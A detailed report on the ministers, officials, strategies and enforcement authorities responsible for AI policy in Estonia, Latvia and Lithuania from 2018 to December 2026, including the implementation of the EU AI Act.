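# Who is responsible for AI policy in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, 2018 to 2026

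## The first AI strategies and the officials behind them, 2018 to 2021

In December 2026, the Minister of Justice and Digital Affairs is responsible for AI policy in Estonia. In Latvia it is the Minister of Smart Administration and Regional Development, and in Lithuania the Minister of the Economy and Innovation.

In all three Baltic states, the AI portfolio, meaning formal responsibility within a government for AI policy, has always been part of a minister's wider remit. The minister answers for the policy politically, while a senior official writes the plans and runs them.

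The senior official responsible for AI policy in Estonia is the Government CIO (chief information officer), who runs digital policy across government. The CIO is a civil servant with the rank of deputy secretary general, one step below a ministry's top official. The government chief data officer works with the CIO on how public bodies hold, share and use data, including for AI. Latvia gives the job to a deputy state secretary, a civil servant of equivalent rank. In Lithuania, the job belongs to a deputy minister, a political appointee who normally leaves with the minister, so a change of government can remove both.

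Estonia had six ministers in charge of IT between August 2018 and the end of 2021: Rene Tammist, Marti Kuusik, Kert Kingo, Kaimar Karu, Raul Siem and Andres Sutt. Kuusik resigned in April 2019, the day after he was sworn in. Siim Sikkut was Government CIO under all six.

The three governments wrote their first AI plans at about the same time because the European Commission had asked for them. In December 2018 the Commission published a coordinated plan on AI and encouraged every member state to have a national strategy by the middle of 2019, including investment levels and implementation measures. Lithuania published its strategy in the spring of 2019 and Estonia followed in July. Latvia's paper went to its cabinet in February 2020.

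### Estonia's expert group, 2018 to 2019

Estonia had begun before the request came. In mid-2018, the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications and the Government Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, set up an expert group of officials, academics and company representatives. Sikkut chaired it, and Ott Velsberg, the government chief data officer, was his alternate. The consultancy EY supported the work and prepared the report, which Estonia's AI Taskforce (2019) published in May 2019.

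The group called a practical AI application a *kratt*. In Estonian folklore, a kratt is a servant that its master builds from hay and old household items. It does harm if left unattended. Sikkut used the comparison in his foreword to argue for care as well as speed. He noted that a third of Estonians thought kratts could bring many benefits, and that 67% expected the government to be rather careful with them.

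By May 2019 public bodies had put 16 kratts into use or testing, up from a few a year earlier. The agricultural registers board had one that detected whether farmers were mowing their meadows, as a check on subsidies. The police used another to predict where highway patrols would be needed, and the Unemployment Insurance Fund profiled jobseekers and suggested vacancies to them. According to the taskforce, these all helped officials make decisions but made none by themselves.

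Several other governments were by then writing long-term visions for AI. The taskforce wanted Estonia to start with as many pilots as possible, in as many fields as possible, and to leave a long-term strategy until 2021. It reasoned that nobody could yet tell from Estonian experience where the benefits and dangers lay. Given that uncertainty, it also declined to pick priority sectors, because a short list might hold back a use that nobody had thought of.

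Managers in public bodies often did not know what AI could do, and officials lacked the skills to order it. Many companies had not digitised their own processes, so they had no data for an AI system to use. The taskforce conceded that AI might bring organisations no immediate economic return, but it thought the greater risk was that Estonia would fall permanently behind while waiting for the technology to mature.

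The plan's targets were modest and easy to check: 25 institutions using kratts by the end of 2020, up from ten, and five reusable software components, up from none. The group left out job losses and retraining, reasoning that Estonia's problem was a shortage of workers and that two other ministries were already dealing with the issue.

### The strategy of July 2019

The e-Estonia council, the government committee that oversees digital development, approved Estonia's AI action plan on 5 June 2019, according to Estonian World's *Estonia approves the action plan for implementing AI*. The cabinet adopted it on 25 July, when Kingo was IT minister.

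Most of the resulting document, the Government of the Republic of Estonia's *Estonia's national artificial intelligence strategy 2019-2021* (2019), is a table. Almost every line has a responsible agency and a deadline, and there is a column for the budget, which makes it unusually easy to hold someone to the plan. The 52 numbered items fall into four strands: AI in the public sector (30), AI in companies (12), research and education (nine), and the legal environment (one).

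The government put the cost at no less than €10 million over the three years. It acknowledged that this figure counted funding already in existing programmes and did not measure what the work might need. A competence centre for machine learning could receive up to €3 million. Three university research groups, in AI, data science and robotics, shared €1.5 million a year, and an online course for the public had up to €300,000. The estimate for pilot projects in public bodies was at least €500,000 over 2019 and 2020. Many other items have only a dash in the budget column, either because they needed no extra money or because nobody could separate their cost from the rest of an agency's spending.

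Sikkut's Government CIO Office was in charge. A steering group under the economic affairs ministry monitored progress and had to give the e-Estonia council an overview once a year.

The number of public-sector uses rose quickly. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020), a survey by a non-profit that studies automated decisions, put it at 23 or more in October 2019. By August 2020 the project's website listed over 50, the goal the government's digital agenda had set for 2021. These totals slightly overstate the programme's progress, since the count of 16 included systems still in testing, and the later list may have too. They also don't measure whether any of the systems improved a service.

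AlgorithmWatch found that public discussion in Estonia focused on AI's potential, and that people acknowledged the risks but did not debate them widely. In 2019 the taskforce named data quality and a shortage of knowledge and skills as obstacles. Both were still among the main barriers in 2025, according to *Ülevaade tehisintellekti lahenduste loomisest avaliku sektori asutustes* (2025), an overview that the National Audit Office (Riigikontroll) sent to parliament.

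### Velsberg, data and the Bürokratt plan

Much of the strategy fell within Velsberg's field. It provided for data audits, workshops in which agencies would catalogue their data, and a rule that any new government IT system must produce data in a form that later AI projects could use. It also proposed more chief data officers, at least one in each ministry, and set the funding request for February 2020.

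AlgorithmWatch also repeated a *Wired* report that the Ministry of Justice had asked the chief data officer to design a "robot judge" for claims under €7,000. The story spread widely. In 2022 the ministry denied that Estonia was developing one.

Bürokratt, a pun on kratt and bureaucrat, was the most ambitious item on the list. Agencies were buying chatbots and other AI tools separately, and the taskforce feared that these would never work together. It credited much of the success of Estonia's digital state to information systems that exchange data, and it wanted kratts to do the same from the outset. The plan combined common arrangements that would let different agencies' AI systems work together with a single virtual assistant through which people could use public services without first working out which office provides them.

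The strategy set deadlines of December 2019 for the assistant's concept and September 2020 for a pilot. The budget was to wait until the concept was ready. The economic affairs ministry published its vision paper early in 2020. Finland was working on a similar assistant called Aurora, and AlgorithmWatch said Estonia hoped to join the two so that people could use either country's services through one assistant. That plan was still at an early stage in 2020.

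### The "Kratt law" and who is liable

Estonia passed no "Kratt law" settling who is liable when an algorithm does damage, although some accounts say it did so in 2018. The expert group first met in August of that year, and in its May 2019 report it advised against a special act.

It argued that a kratt is a tool that carries out tasks people set, however much freedom they give it, and that no existing system had intentions independent of people. It concluded that the law should continue to address people and organisations. Making an AI system a legal person, it said, would create only an illusion of certainty, because somebody would still have to pay for the damage.

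The taskforce therefore proposed separate rules for public bodies and private parties. When a public body uses a kratt, the law should treat the kratt's acts as the body's own, and the state should not be able to escape responsibility by blaming the developer or faulty data. Between private parties, the kratt's acts should count as those of its user, because whoever benefits from self-learning software should bear the risk of its errors, even unpredictable ones. The user might then share the cost with the developer or manufacturer.

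Estonian law already imposed strict liability, which applies without fault, for unusually dangerous things and activities. The taskforce thought courts could extend this case by case to some AI systems, most likely medical applications and service robots. It saw a gap for consumers, because someone injured by a product must prove both the damage and its cause, which may be technically impossible when the product is a learning system. It also proposed making it a crime to create a kratt that endangers property or the environment.

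All this required amending several existing laws. The legal part of the July strategy therefore set only one task, which was for the Ministry of Justice to send parliament a "kratt-law" package by June 2020. The nickname probably explains some of the later confusion.

There was no bill by that date. On 14 August 2020 the ministry circulated a statement of legislative intent, the paper that precedes a draft law in Estonia (Justiitsministeerium, *Algoritmiliste süsteemide mõjude reguleerimise väljatöötamise kavatsus („krati VTK“)*, 2020). The ministry went against the taskforce's advice and chose a new standalone act, with a draft due in the first half of 2021 and entry into force in 2022.

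The ministry had shifted its attention from liability to fundamental rights. It cited two cases from abroad. In Sweden, a faulty algorithm had stopped payments to 70,000 unemployed people. In Houston, a school authority had used an algorithm to end teachers' contracts and could not explain in court how it worked. The ministry meant to cover both programs that learn and programs with fixed rules, since either can do this kind of harm.

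Under its outline, anyone planning a high-risk system would first assess in writing how it would affect fundamental rights. People would have a right to know when they were talking to a machine, and a supervisory authority would hear complaints. Human oversight would mean periodic checks of the system, since a person could not review every decision. An agency could issue a fully automatic decision only where a specific law allowed it and the decision involved no discretion.

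The outline did not cover civil liability, the subject that had made the "Kratt law" famous. The ministry set the subject aside because it expected the EU to take it up. It also thought that Estonian rules that differed from those of other countries could fragment the single market and make Estonian companies less competitive.

The proposal got no further than consultation. The ministry's annual report for 2020, Justiitsministeerium's *Õiguskorra tulemusvaldkonna 2020. aasta aruanne* (2021), records only that the intent paper went through consultation in the second half of the year. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, an EU regulation that covers many of the same issues, and no separate Estonian act followed. The ministry had wanted to amend the Administrative Procedure Act at the same time. Riigikogu põhiseaduskomisjon's *PÕSK protokoll nr 171* (2026) lists the second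 reading of a government bill to amend that act on the agenda of parliament's constitutional committee in June 2026.

Estonia did enact narrower rules, which drew less notice. By 2019 parliament had authorised automated administrative decisions in taxation, environmental fees and unemployment insurance, as Pilving and Mikiver pointed out in an article for the Estonian courts' yearbook. Mikiver, an adviser at the justice ministry, was also the contact for the intent paper. According to AlgorithmWatch, a council member of the Unemployment Insurance Fund said that software alone made half of the fund's decisions on benefits. This seems to conflict with the taskforce's statement that no kratt decided anything by itself. The likeliest explanation is that the taskforce's definition of a kratt excluded software that applies fixed rules to a claim.

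### Lithuania and Latvia

Lithuania's Ministry of the Economy and Innovation (EIMIN) produced the country's strategy with outside experts. The minister was Virginijus Sinkevičius, who left at the end of 2019 to become an EU commissioner. Aušrinė Armonaitė took over the ministry in December 2020. Like Estonia's strategy, Lithuania's addressed skills, research, data and business use of AI, but it gave more prominence to ethics. The ministry proposed an AI ethics committee to examine effects on fundamental rights. It also proposed a regulatory sandbox, where public bodies could test AI under supervision for a limited time before deciding whether to adopt it.

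These were recommendations, and it is harder to establish how far the ministry carried them out than it is in Estonia, where an outsider can check each item in the table against its date. The politician named on the strategy also left within the year.

In Latvia, VARAM, then called the Ministry of Environmental Protection and Regional Development, was responsible for AI policy. In February 2020, under its minister, Juris Pūce, it presented the cabinet with a report on the development of AI solutions. Artūrs Toms Plešs succeeded Pūce that December.

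The Latvian document was an information report, in which a ministry describes a situation to the cabinet and proposes what to do next. The cabinet normally takes note of such a report. Other ministries acquire duties only if the cabinet writes them into its minutes, and money comes separately, through the state budget. In a funded strategy, the duties and money are settled in advance. An information report is quick and can still be used to assign tasks, and VARAM chose the form again in February 2025 to set out which institutions would apply the AI Act. But what happens after the report depends more on later ministers than it would under a funded strategy.

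Only Estonia gave its plan a total budget, although the €10 million was not new. Most of its deadlines fell between September 2019 and the end of 2020, and it missed the best known, the bill due in June 2020. The Estonian strategy names a responsible office rather than a person and gives a contact address, and everyone involved knew that the office was Sikkut's. In Latvia and Lithuania a ministry was responsible, which in practice meant its minister, and both countries had replaced that minister by the end of 2020.

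## Changes of minister and ministry, 2022 to December 2026

### Estonia's second strategy

Luukas Ilves took over from Sikkut as Government CIO in January 2022, according to the e-Governance Conference's *Luukas Kristjan Ilves*. Before that, he was head of strategy at Guardtime, a blockchain company. AI was a small part of his new job. Techritory's *Luukas Ilves*, a speaker profile from a technology conference, lists digital public services, cyber security and telecommunications among his responsibilities.

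The economic affairs ministry's second Kratt strategy covered 2022 and 2023. Its main aims were to bring AI into public bodies that had none, improve the digital services people used most, and help companies adopt AI. Digital Watch's *Estonia's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (Kratt Strategy) for 2022–2023* gives the budget as at least €20 million over two years. The first strategy had €10 million over three years, so the yearly budget roughly tripled.

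The ministry wanted public institutions to be using 130 AI systems by 2023, up from 80, and the number of institutions using them to reach 60, up from 40. The starting figure of 40 was already above Estonia's first goal of 25. The ministry also wanted ten widely used digital services to include AI, a target that comes closer to measuring public use than a count of systems does. It wanted 1,800 open datasets, up from 709, and the launch of Bürokratt, the virtual assistant from the first strategy.

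For companies, the ministry planned 150 feasibility studies for AI and robotics, 27 pilot or demonstration projects and training for 450 industrial workers. It also counted grants of €56 million to help companies automate, €19.84 million for joint research and development, and €16.48 million for applied research. These total about €92 million, so most of the money must have come from outside the strategy's own €20 million. Some of it may have come from a separate €100 million for general digitisation, which also included AI projects. Funding for AI research stayed at €1.5 million a year.

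The legal tasks were to take part in the EU's negotiations on the AI Act and to take up civil liability for AI and the amendment of the Administrative Procedure Act, both left over from 2020.

In 2024, a white paper on data and AI and an action plan replaced the strategy. The white paper sets the direction until 2030, and the action plan sets out the work from 2024 to the end of December 2026. The white paper treats data policy and AI policy as one subject, as Velsberg's part of the first strategy had begun to do. It is the first of Estonia's AI plans to cover more than three years.

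### Estonia moves digital affairs to the justice ministry

Andres Sutt, the last of the six IT ministers Sikkut had served under, left the post in July 2022. Kristjan Järvan followed him as minister of entrepreneurship and information technology and stayed for nine months. Tiit Riisalo took over in April 2023 as minister of economic affairs and information technology.

In February 2024 Riisalo confirmed Joonas Heiter as head of Estonia's Information System Authority, which looks after the state's information systems. He said that the digital state would have to adapt to AI and automation, according to the authority's *Joonas Heiter will be the Director General of the Information System Authority* (2024). Ilves resigned as CIO the same month. He became an adviser to the ministry's secretary general and later advised Ukraine's digital ministry.

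Estonia changed both the minister and the ministry responsible for AI in July 2024, when Kristen Michal formed his government, combined digital affairs with justice and gave both to Liisa-Ly Pakosta. Tech Europe's *Liisa-Ly Pakosta* dates her appointment to 23 July. The AI portfolio stayed with the Eesti 200 party, to which both Riisalo and Pakosta belong.

From 2019 until the transfer, the economic affairs ministry promoted AI and the justice ministry wrote the legal rules for it. Pakosta then became responsible for both. This should make it easier to draft a law alongside the policy it serves, but it also means one minister has to weigh speed against caution without a cabinet colleague arguing the other side.

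When Pakosta arrived, Ilves's former post as CIO had been vacant since February. ERR News' *Replacement deputy secretary general for digital development may be scrapped* reported that she was considering whether to fill it at all. The job covered so many fields that she doubted the state could hire a good enough candidate on a public salary, and she thought appointing an official with narrower duties might be wiser. She put off a new competition until parliament had amended the law on the organisation of government, a change that could take effect on 1 November 2024. Estonia's digital policy was therefore without its most senior official for much of 2024, when the ministry was also moving.

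The economy ministry kept the policies aimed at companies. In September 2026 its new deputy secretary general, Sigrid Rajalo, took on corporate research and development, venture capital, the digital business environment and regulatory sandboxes, according to Daily Baltic's *Sigrid Rajalo to lead Estonia's innovation and economic development policy* (2026). She also oversees Accelerate Estonia, a state programme for testing new business ideas. A company that wants a grant to try out AI will therefore probably deal with the economy ministry, while the rules on what its system may do come from Pakosta's ministry.

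Erkki Keldo, minister of economy and industry since July 2024, moved to the climate and energy ministry in a reshuffle on 15 September 2026. He replaced Sutt, the former IT minister, who was leaving for the private sector. Liina Vahtras took over Keldo's previous post. She had been running e-Residency, the programme that gives foreigners an Estonian digital identity, according to Xinhua's *Estonian president appoints new defense, economy and energy ministers* (2026).

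Pakosta kept her post in the reshuffle, and the Estonian Government still listed her as minister in mid-November. By December 2026 she had held the AI portfolio for more than 28 months, longer than Järvan and Riisalo combined.

### Latvia: five ministers and a new centre

Artūrs Toms Plešs led VARAM from December 2020 until December 2022, when Māris Sprindžuks replaced him. Inga Bērziņa succeeded Sprindžuks in September 2023.

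In July 2024, under Bērziņa, the ministry handed most of its environmental work to the Ministry of Climate and Energy and became the Ministry of Smart Administration and Regional Development. It kept the abbreviation VARAM because the Latvian words for "smart administration" and "environmental protection" begin with the same letters. Unlike Estonia's reorganisation in the same month, this one left the AI portfolio in the same building with the same staff.

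Bērziņa left in June 2025. The interior minister, Rihards Kozlovskis, carried out her duties from 16 June, according to the Latvian Cabinet of Ministers' *Minister for Smart Administration and Regional Development*. Raimonds Čudars took over before the end of the month. Čudars, a lawyer, had led the council of Salaspils, a town near Riga, for 13 years and then served as climate and energy minister. Techritory's *Raimonds Čudars* describes a very broad remit, from e-government and regional development to nature protection, and lists stronger support for AI in business, education and public administration among his priorities.

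He inherited the Artificial Intelligence Centre, which the government had set up earlier in 2025 under a law that parliament passed for the purpose. The Centre's tasks include developing AI for public bodies and promoting its use, so that they take a common approach and use it responsibly. Signe Bāliņa, who heads the Latvian information and communications technology association, chairs the Centre's council.

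President Edgars Rinkēvičs told Čudars at a meeting on 22 July 2025 that the Centre was starting practical work too slowly and that further delay should not be allowed. The Baltic Times' *Launch of practical operation of the Artificial Intelligence Centre is too slow* (2025) quotes him as saying that the situation "does not create a positive image for potential partners". He wanted the Centre to decide on its first tasks and projects as soon as possible.

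Čudars's adviser, Sabīne Spurķe, replied that a director was being selected and that the ministry would work out the Centre's goals, tasks and deadlines with the new director. This explained the delay but also tended to support the complaint, since the Centre existed in law before anyone had decided what it would do first. Čudars had been minister for only a few weeks, so most of the delay occurred under Bērziņa.

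Čudars was minister for about eleven months. In May 2026, a coalition led by Andris Kulbergs of the United List, an alliance of parties, replaced Evika Siliņa's government. Via Baltica's *Latvia* (2026) reported that parliament would vote on the new cabinet on 28 May, with Edgars Tavars as minister for the Ministry of Smart Administration and Regional Development (VARAM). According to the ministry, Čudars had a working visit to Germany planned for 26 to 28 May.

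In July the ministry announced the start of EUNOMIA.AI, a 36-month European project to bring trustworthy generative AI into public administrations. Partners discussed it in Granada in October.

Latvia held a parliamentary election that month, and Kulbergs formed a second government, this time with only the National Alliance. The two parties have 51 of the 100 seats. Daily Baltic's *Kulbergs presents proposed cabinet and government declaration* (2026) listed Tavars, who chairs the board of the Latvian Green Party, for the same ministry. Parliament approved the government on 17 November.

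Gatis Ozols, VARAM's deputy state secretary for digital transformation, has followed these changes longer than any other official and worked under both Bērziņa and Čudars. Latvia depends on an official like him more than its neighbours do because its written plans are less detailed. The main ones are the 2020 information report and the digital transformation guidelines for 2021 to 2027, in which AI is one technology among several.

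### Lithuania: an official becomes minister

Aušrinė Armonaitė was minister at EIMIN for a full parliamentary term, from December 2020 to December 2024, longer than any other minister in the three countries has held the AI portfolio. Eglė Markevičiūtė, her deputy for innovation and digital policy, resigned during the term, as the ministry recorded in *Neringa Morozaitė-Rasmussen to become new Deputy Minister*.

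Lukas Savickas succeeded Armonaitė as minister in December 2024. According to L24, his deputy Andžej Trachimovič spoke for the ministry on AI in January 2025, when parliament passed amendments to speed up AI development. Savickas left after nine months, and Edvinas Grikšas took office on 25 September 2025.

Grikšas had worked on innovation policy at Lithuania's Ministry of the Economy and Innovation under both Armonaitė and Savickas before he became minister. The ministry's *Edvinas Grikšas CV* shows that he joined its innovation policy division as a senior official in June 2020, became head of the division in October 2021, and led the larger innovation policy group from February 2024.

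Edvinas Griksas, the Minister of Economy and Innovation, divided the work among his deputies in the autumn of 2025. One of them, Darius Zailskas, started on 20 October after more than 15 years in technology, data infrastructure and logistics. The ministry's announcement, *The Minister of Economy and Innovation Edvinas Griksas presents his political team*, lists his duties as state digitalisation, the IT sector, public procurement, better regulation and AI. In 2026 Zailskas presented Lithuania's AI policy at the WSIS Forum, a UN conference on digital policy in Geneva.

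The government changed again the following summer. Prime Minister Inga Ruginienė resigned in June 2026 after a reshuffle of the coalition, and parliament chose Mindaugas Sinkevičius to replace her. He was the third Social Democrat to lead the government since the 2024 election, as Euronews' *Lithuania's parliament approves Sinkevičius as prime minister* (2026) noted, and he had briefly been economy minister himself. (Virginijus Sinkevičius, the minister behind the 2019 strategy, is a different politician.)

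The coalition deal left the economy ministry with the Farmers and Greens and their allies, Euronews (2026) reported in June. That probably allowed Grikšas to stay. When the cabinet was sworn in on 14 July, he kept his post and Savickas returned as energy minister, according to the Lithuanian Government's *The 21st Government of the Republic of Lithuania was sworn in*.

Sinkevičius also appointed an adviser on AI, Linas Eriksonas, in September 2026. Lrytas' *M. Sinkevičiaus patarėja teisės klausimais* (2026) reported that Eriksonas is a lecturer and AI specialist with a doctorate from the University of Aberdeen and more than ten years in technology consulting. He is one of ten advisers, and another, Dalia Markinienė, handles IT and digitalisation. Eriksonas can raise AI with the prime minister, but Grikšas still holds the AI portfolio.

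### Lithuania's plans and their legal status

The National Audit Office of Lithuania found that the country was the second in the EU to develop a national AI strategy, but that the government had never adopted the 2019 strategy or made it a planning document. The law firm Walless, in *Lithuania's AI direction, explained by Guoda Šileikytė and Dovilė Jakimonytė on Lexology* (2026), wrote that Lithuania was the second EU country to adopt such a strategy. The auditors' account is more reliable, since they also checked the plans for 2021 to 2030 and found no goals, measures or funding in them for AI in the public sector.

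The 2019 strategy had no budget of its own, but officials used its recommendations in preparing later plans, according to the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*. The most important of these plans was an AI action plan for 2023 to 2026. *Lietuvos dirbtinio intelekto technologijų plėtros veiksmų planas 2023-2026 m* (Liubinavičė and Žemaitytė, 2023) lists the 2019 strategy among its starting points, together with EU documents and a public consultation held between April and August 2022.

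In June 2026 EIMIN announced new guidelines for 2026 to 2035. They have four strands: skills, infrastructure and data, public services, and the economy. Each strand has three objectives, and each objective has three initiatives. The ministry wants public institutions to follow an "AI-first principle", designing their processes and services around what AI can do.

The *National Artificial Intelligence Strategic Guidelines of Lithuania for 2026–2035* measure progress on the first three strands with an international index of governments' readiness for AI, compiled by the consultancy Oxford Insights. The ministry expresses Lithuania's score as a percentage of the average for the G7 group of large economies:

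| Strand | 2025 | 2030 target | 2035 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | 65% | 78% | 90% |
| Infrastructure and data | 74% | 84% | 94% |
| AI in the public sector | 105% | 112% | 121% |

So Lithuania is already ahead of the G7 average on the public sector, even though its own auditors found conditions for developing AI there inadequate. Both findings can be true because the index compares countries, while the auditors looked at what plans and funding Lithuania had. But the ministry could meet its target without fixing what the auditors criticised.

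The measure for the economy is value added per insured person, which the ministry wants to raise from €47,200 in 2024 to €78,544 in 2035, or about 4.7% a year. Prices, investment and much else affect this figure, so it will be weak evidence of whether AI policy worked. The same caution applies to the €10.1 billion that the ministry expects the guidelines to add to the economy.

Most of the initiatives have no deadline or responsible agency. They include a national cloud, more doctoral students, joint purchasing of AI by public bodies and a shared catalogue of data and models. EIMIN's Innovation Agency is responsible for turning them into an action plan with specific measures.

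The guidelines' legal status is also uncertain. In *Lithuania strengthens its artificial intelligence ecosystem*, the ministry said only that it had drawn them up, and named no government resolution or ministerial order. Merkys (2026), in *Lithuania*, an entry on an EU digital skills site, gives 2026 as the year of adoption but doesn't say who adopted them. In 2025 the auditors advised EIMIN to secure a national approach to AI in the public sector. Their *Rekomendacijų stebėsenos ataskaita* (2026), a progress report of 9 September, still lists this advice as awaiting action, and EIMIN has until the end of 2030 to act on it. On this evidence, the guidelines are best read as the ministry's own policy, which a later minister could drop without asking parliament.

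LitAI, the national AI centre, is harder to undo because it has funding. It is an "AI factory", the EU's term for an AI supercomputer with staff who help companies and researchers use it. In November 2025, Grikšas put the cost at €130 million, and Merkys says EU programmes helped secure €90 million of that. Walless gives 2027 as the planned date and expects LitAI to be the only centre of its kind in the Baltics.

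### Who holds the posts in December 2026

Since January 2022, Estonia has had four ministers with the AI portfolio, Latvia five and Lithuania three. Estonia's continuity came from its written plans, which covered every year, even while the CIO's post was empty. Latvia's came from the ministry's senior staff. Lithuania's plans had little legal force, and continuity there came from Grikšas, who stayed in the ministry throughout and rose to run it.

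| | Estonia | Latvia | Lithuania |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Minister** | Liisa-Ly Pakosta, since July 2024 | Edgars Tavars, since May 2026 | Edvinas Grikšas, since September 2025 |
| **Lead official** | Government CIO | Gatis Ozols, deputy state secretary | Darius Zailskas, deputy minister, appointed October 2025 |
| **Ministry** | Justice and Digital Affairs | Smart Administration and Regional Development (VARAM) | Economy and Innovation (EIMIN) |
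| **Governing strategy** | Data and AI white paper 2024–2030; action plan 2024–2026 | Information report of 2020; digital transformation guidelines 2021–2027 | AI guidelines 2026–2035; action plan 2023–2026 |

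## The authorities that enforce the EU's AI Act, 2024 to 2026

The AI Act came into force in August 2024. It applies to companies directly, but the EU left most of the checking to its member states, so each government had to decide which of its bodies would inspect AI systems and fine companies that break the rules. Latvia and Lithuania had each named a lead body by September 2025, while Estonia took longer.

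### What each state has to set up

Every member state needs at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems on the market and can order corrections or fines. It also needs a notifying authority, which approves and monitors the organisations allowed to certify high-risk systems. One market surveillance authority must be the single point of contact for the public, the Commission and other member states. Governments had until 2 August 2025 to name these authorities. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* warns that a state without a market surveillance authority by that date may face infringement proceedings.

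States also list the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as ombudsmen. According to Lithuania's Ministry of Economy and Innovation, these bodies can demand the documents that companies must keep on high-risk systems. They can also ask a market surveillance authority to organise a test of a system. The law firm CMS counts three of these bodies in Estonia, one in Latvia and four in Lithuania in its article *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*.

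A market surveillance authority can monitor systems remotely and examine a company's documents and datasets. It can see a high-risk system's source code only if it needs the code to judge compliance and the documents have not been enough. CMS considers even this limited access excessive in most cases, because code changes continuously and most authorities would struggle to interpret it.

Each state must also have at least one regulatory sandbox open to companies, originally by 2 August 2026. In May 2026 EU negotiators provisionally agreed to postpone the deadline by a year, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Gets First Major Update*.

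The Commission kept control of general-purpose models, the large models on which other companies build products. Its AI Office supervises them, and only the Commission can fine their providers. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff that summer.

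The AI Office also supervises an AI system when the same company provides both the system and its underlying model. Baltic regulators will therefore mostly deal with companies that build on someone else's model, and with businesses and public bodies that use AI.

The EU's "digital omnibus" on AI, the first substantive amendment to the Act, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of those rules were due to apply. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems as 2 December 2027. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists AI used in employment, education and credit assessment among these systems. CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* gives the date for high-risk AI inside products such as machinery,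 toys and lifts as 2 August 2028.

### Latvia's division of February 2025

On 25 February 2025 the Latvian cabinet considered an information report from VARAM, then led by Inga Bērziņa, on how to apply the Act. VARAM took responsibility for overall implementation and for dealing with the Commission. The Ministry of Economics became the notifying authority, and the Ombudsman became the body for fundamental rights.

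Thirteen Latvian bodies share market surveillance. They include the Consumer Rights Protection Centre, the Health Inspectorate, the authorities for aviation, shipping, railways and road traffic, and three security and intelligence services. The Bank of Latvia covers the financial institutions it already supervises. The Data State Inspectorate, which enforces data protection law, probably has the hardest job because it is to oversee both prohibited practices and high-risk systems.

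The Consumer Rights Protection Centre is Latvia's single point of contact. Latvia and Lithuania were among only seven EU countries that had set one up by mid-September 2025, according to Newswav's *Ireland appoints 15 authorities to check on businesses’ AI Act compliance*. In April 2026, the Commission's list of contact points had an asterisk beside countries whose decision still awaited final adoption. Latvia had no asterisk, so the Centre's role appears settled.

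The powers of the other bodies are less certain. The information report listed the laws and regulations Latvia would have to change and the extra resources the institutions might need, but such a report cannot itself amend a law. In November 2025 the European Commission's *Digital Public Administration Factsheet 2025* on Latvia still described the arrangements as ones the country "will apply". It is unclear how many of the necessary amendments Latvia has passed since then, and therefore which of the thirteen bodies can already impose a fine under the Act.

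### Lithuania's law of November 2026

Lithuania began with a project at the economy ministry, EIMIN, from March to September 2024, run by Kurk Lietuvai, a government programme that places professionals in ministries for short projects. Kurk Lietuvai's *National artificial intelligence (AI) governance* (2024) reports that nobody had yet assigned the duties in the Act and that the government's support for AI was fragmented. The team set out to solve both problems with a single model for supervising and promoting AI. It held a series of forums on the draft and finished the model in August.

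Lithuania's parliament, the Seimas, then amended its law on online services, the *Informacinės visuomenės paslaugų įstatymas* (2006). The law now makes the telecoms regulator, the Communications Regulatory Authority (RRT), a market surveillance authority and the single point of contact. The change was probably among the AI amendments that the Seimas passed in January 2025. Jūratė Šovienė heads RRT.

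Dividing the duties in detail took much longer. EIMIN and RRT drafted the bill together, according to the explanatory memorandum to the Lithuanian government's *Lietuvos Respublikos įstatymo „Dėl Europos Sąjungos dirbtinio intelekto akto įgyvendinimo“ projekto*. The minister, Edvinas Grikšas, said the bill was meant mainly to organise the work of state institutions and was aimed less at companies. Parliament adopted it on 5 November 2026 by 92 votes to none, with three abstentions, according to Daily Baltic's *Lithuanian parliament adopts law to implement EU AI Act* (2026). It took effect on 1 December, according to 15min's *Nuo gruodžio*.

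Under the law, RRT coordinates the other authorities and enforces the transparency rules, such as the requirement that people know when they are talking to an AI system. The Bank of Lithuania supervises AI in finance, the State Data Protection Inspectorate supervises biometrics and the State Labour Inspectorate supervises employment, according to a parliamentary press release, ELTA's *Ekonomikos ir inovacijų komitetas* (2026). There are 11 supervising authorities in all.

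EIMIN's Innovation Agency is the notifying authority. ELTA's release *Numatoma sukurti dirbtinio intelekto sistemos teisinį reguliavimą* (2026) says that the agency will also advise companies, promote AI literacy and create the regulatory sandbox, where companies can test their systems for free. A May 2026 draft from the Lithuanian government gave the job of advising public bodies to the State Digital Solutions Agency.

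The Innovation Agency takes on these duties during a reorganisation. In August 2026 its head said the ministry expected it to work with 22–34% fewer people (Juozapaitis, 2026, *Vadovė*). Kraujelytė reported in *Pertvarka pribrendo* that the agency was due to dismiss 55 employees by 9 December, eight days after the law took effect.

### Estonia's unfinished designation

Estonia plans to rely on two existing bodies: the Consumer Protection and Technical Regulatory Authority (TTJA), which already inspects products and telecoms, and the Data Protection Inspectorate. The government needs an implementing law to give them their powers under the Act.

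In April 2026, eight months after the deadline, the Commission's list had no contact point for Estonia or for eighteen other states, including Germany and France.

*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, September 2026) maps authorities in 30 European countries, including some that the Commission's pages had not yet listed. A government missing from those pages may therefore still have made decisions about its authorities. The mapping puts Estonia in the minority of countries that concentrate supervision in one main body, which fits a plan led by TTJA. But about a sixth of the entries in the database rely on secondary sources, so the classification is weak evidence that an Estonian law is in force.

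The omnibus has made the delay in setting up authorities less serious, because most high-risk obligations don't apply until December 2027. Until then, a state without a working authority is mainly failing to enforce the bans and the transparency rules.

| | Estonia | Latvia | Lithuania |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Single point of contact** | None on the Commission's list in April 2026 | Consumer Rights Protection Centre | RRT |
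| **Market surveillance** | TTJA and Data Protection Inspectorate (planned) | 13 bodies | 11 bodies |
| **Notifying authority** | Not confirmed | Ministry of Economics | Innovation Agency |
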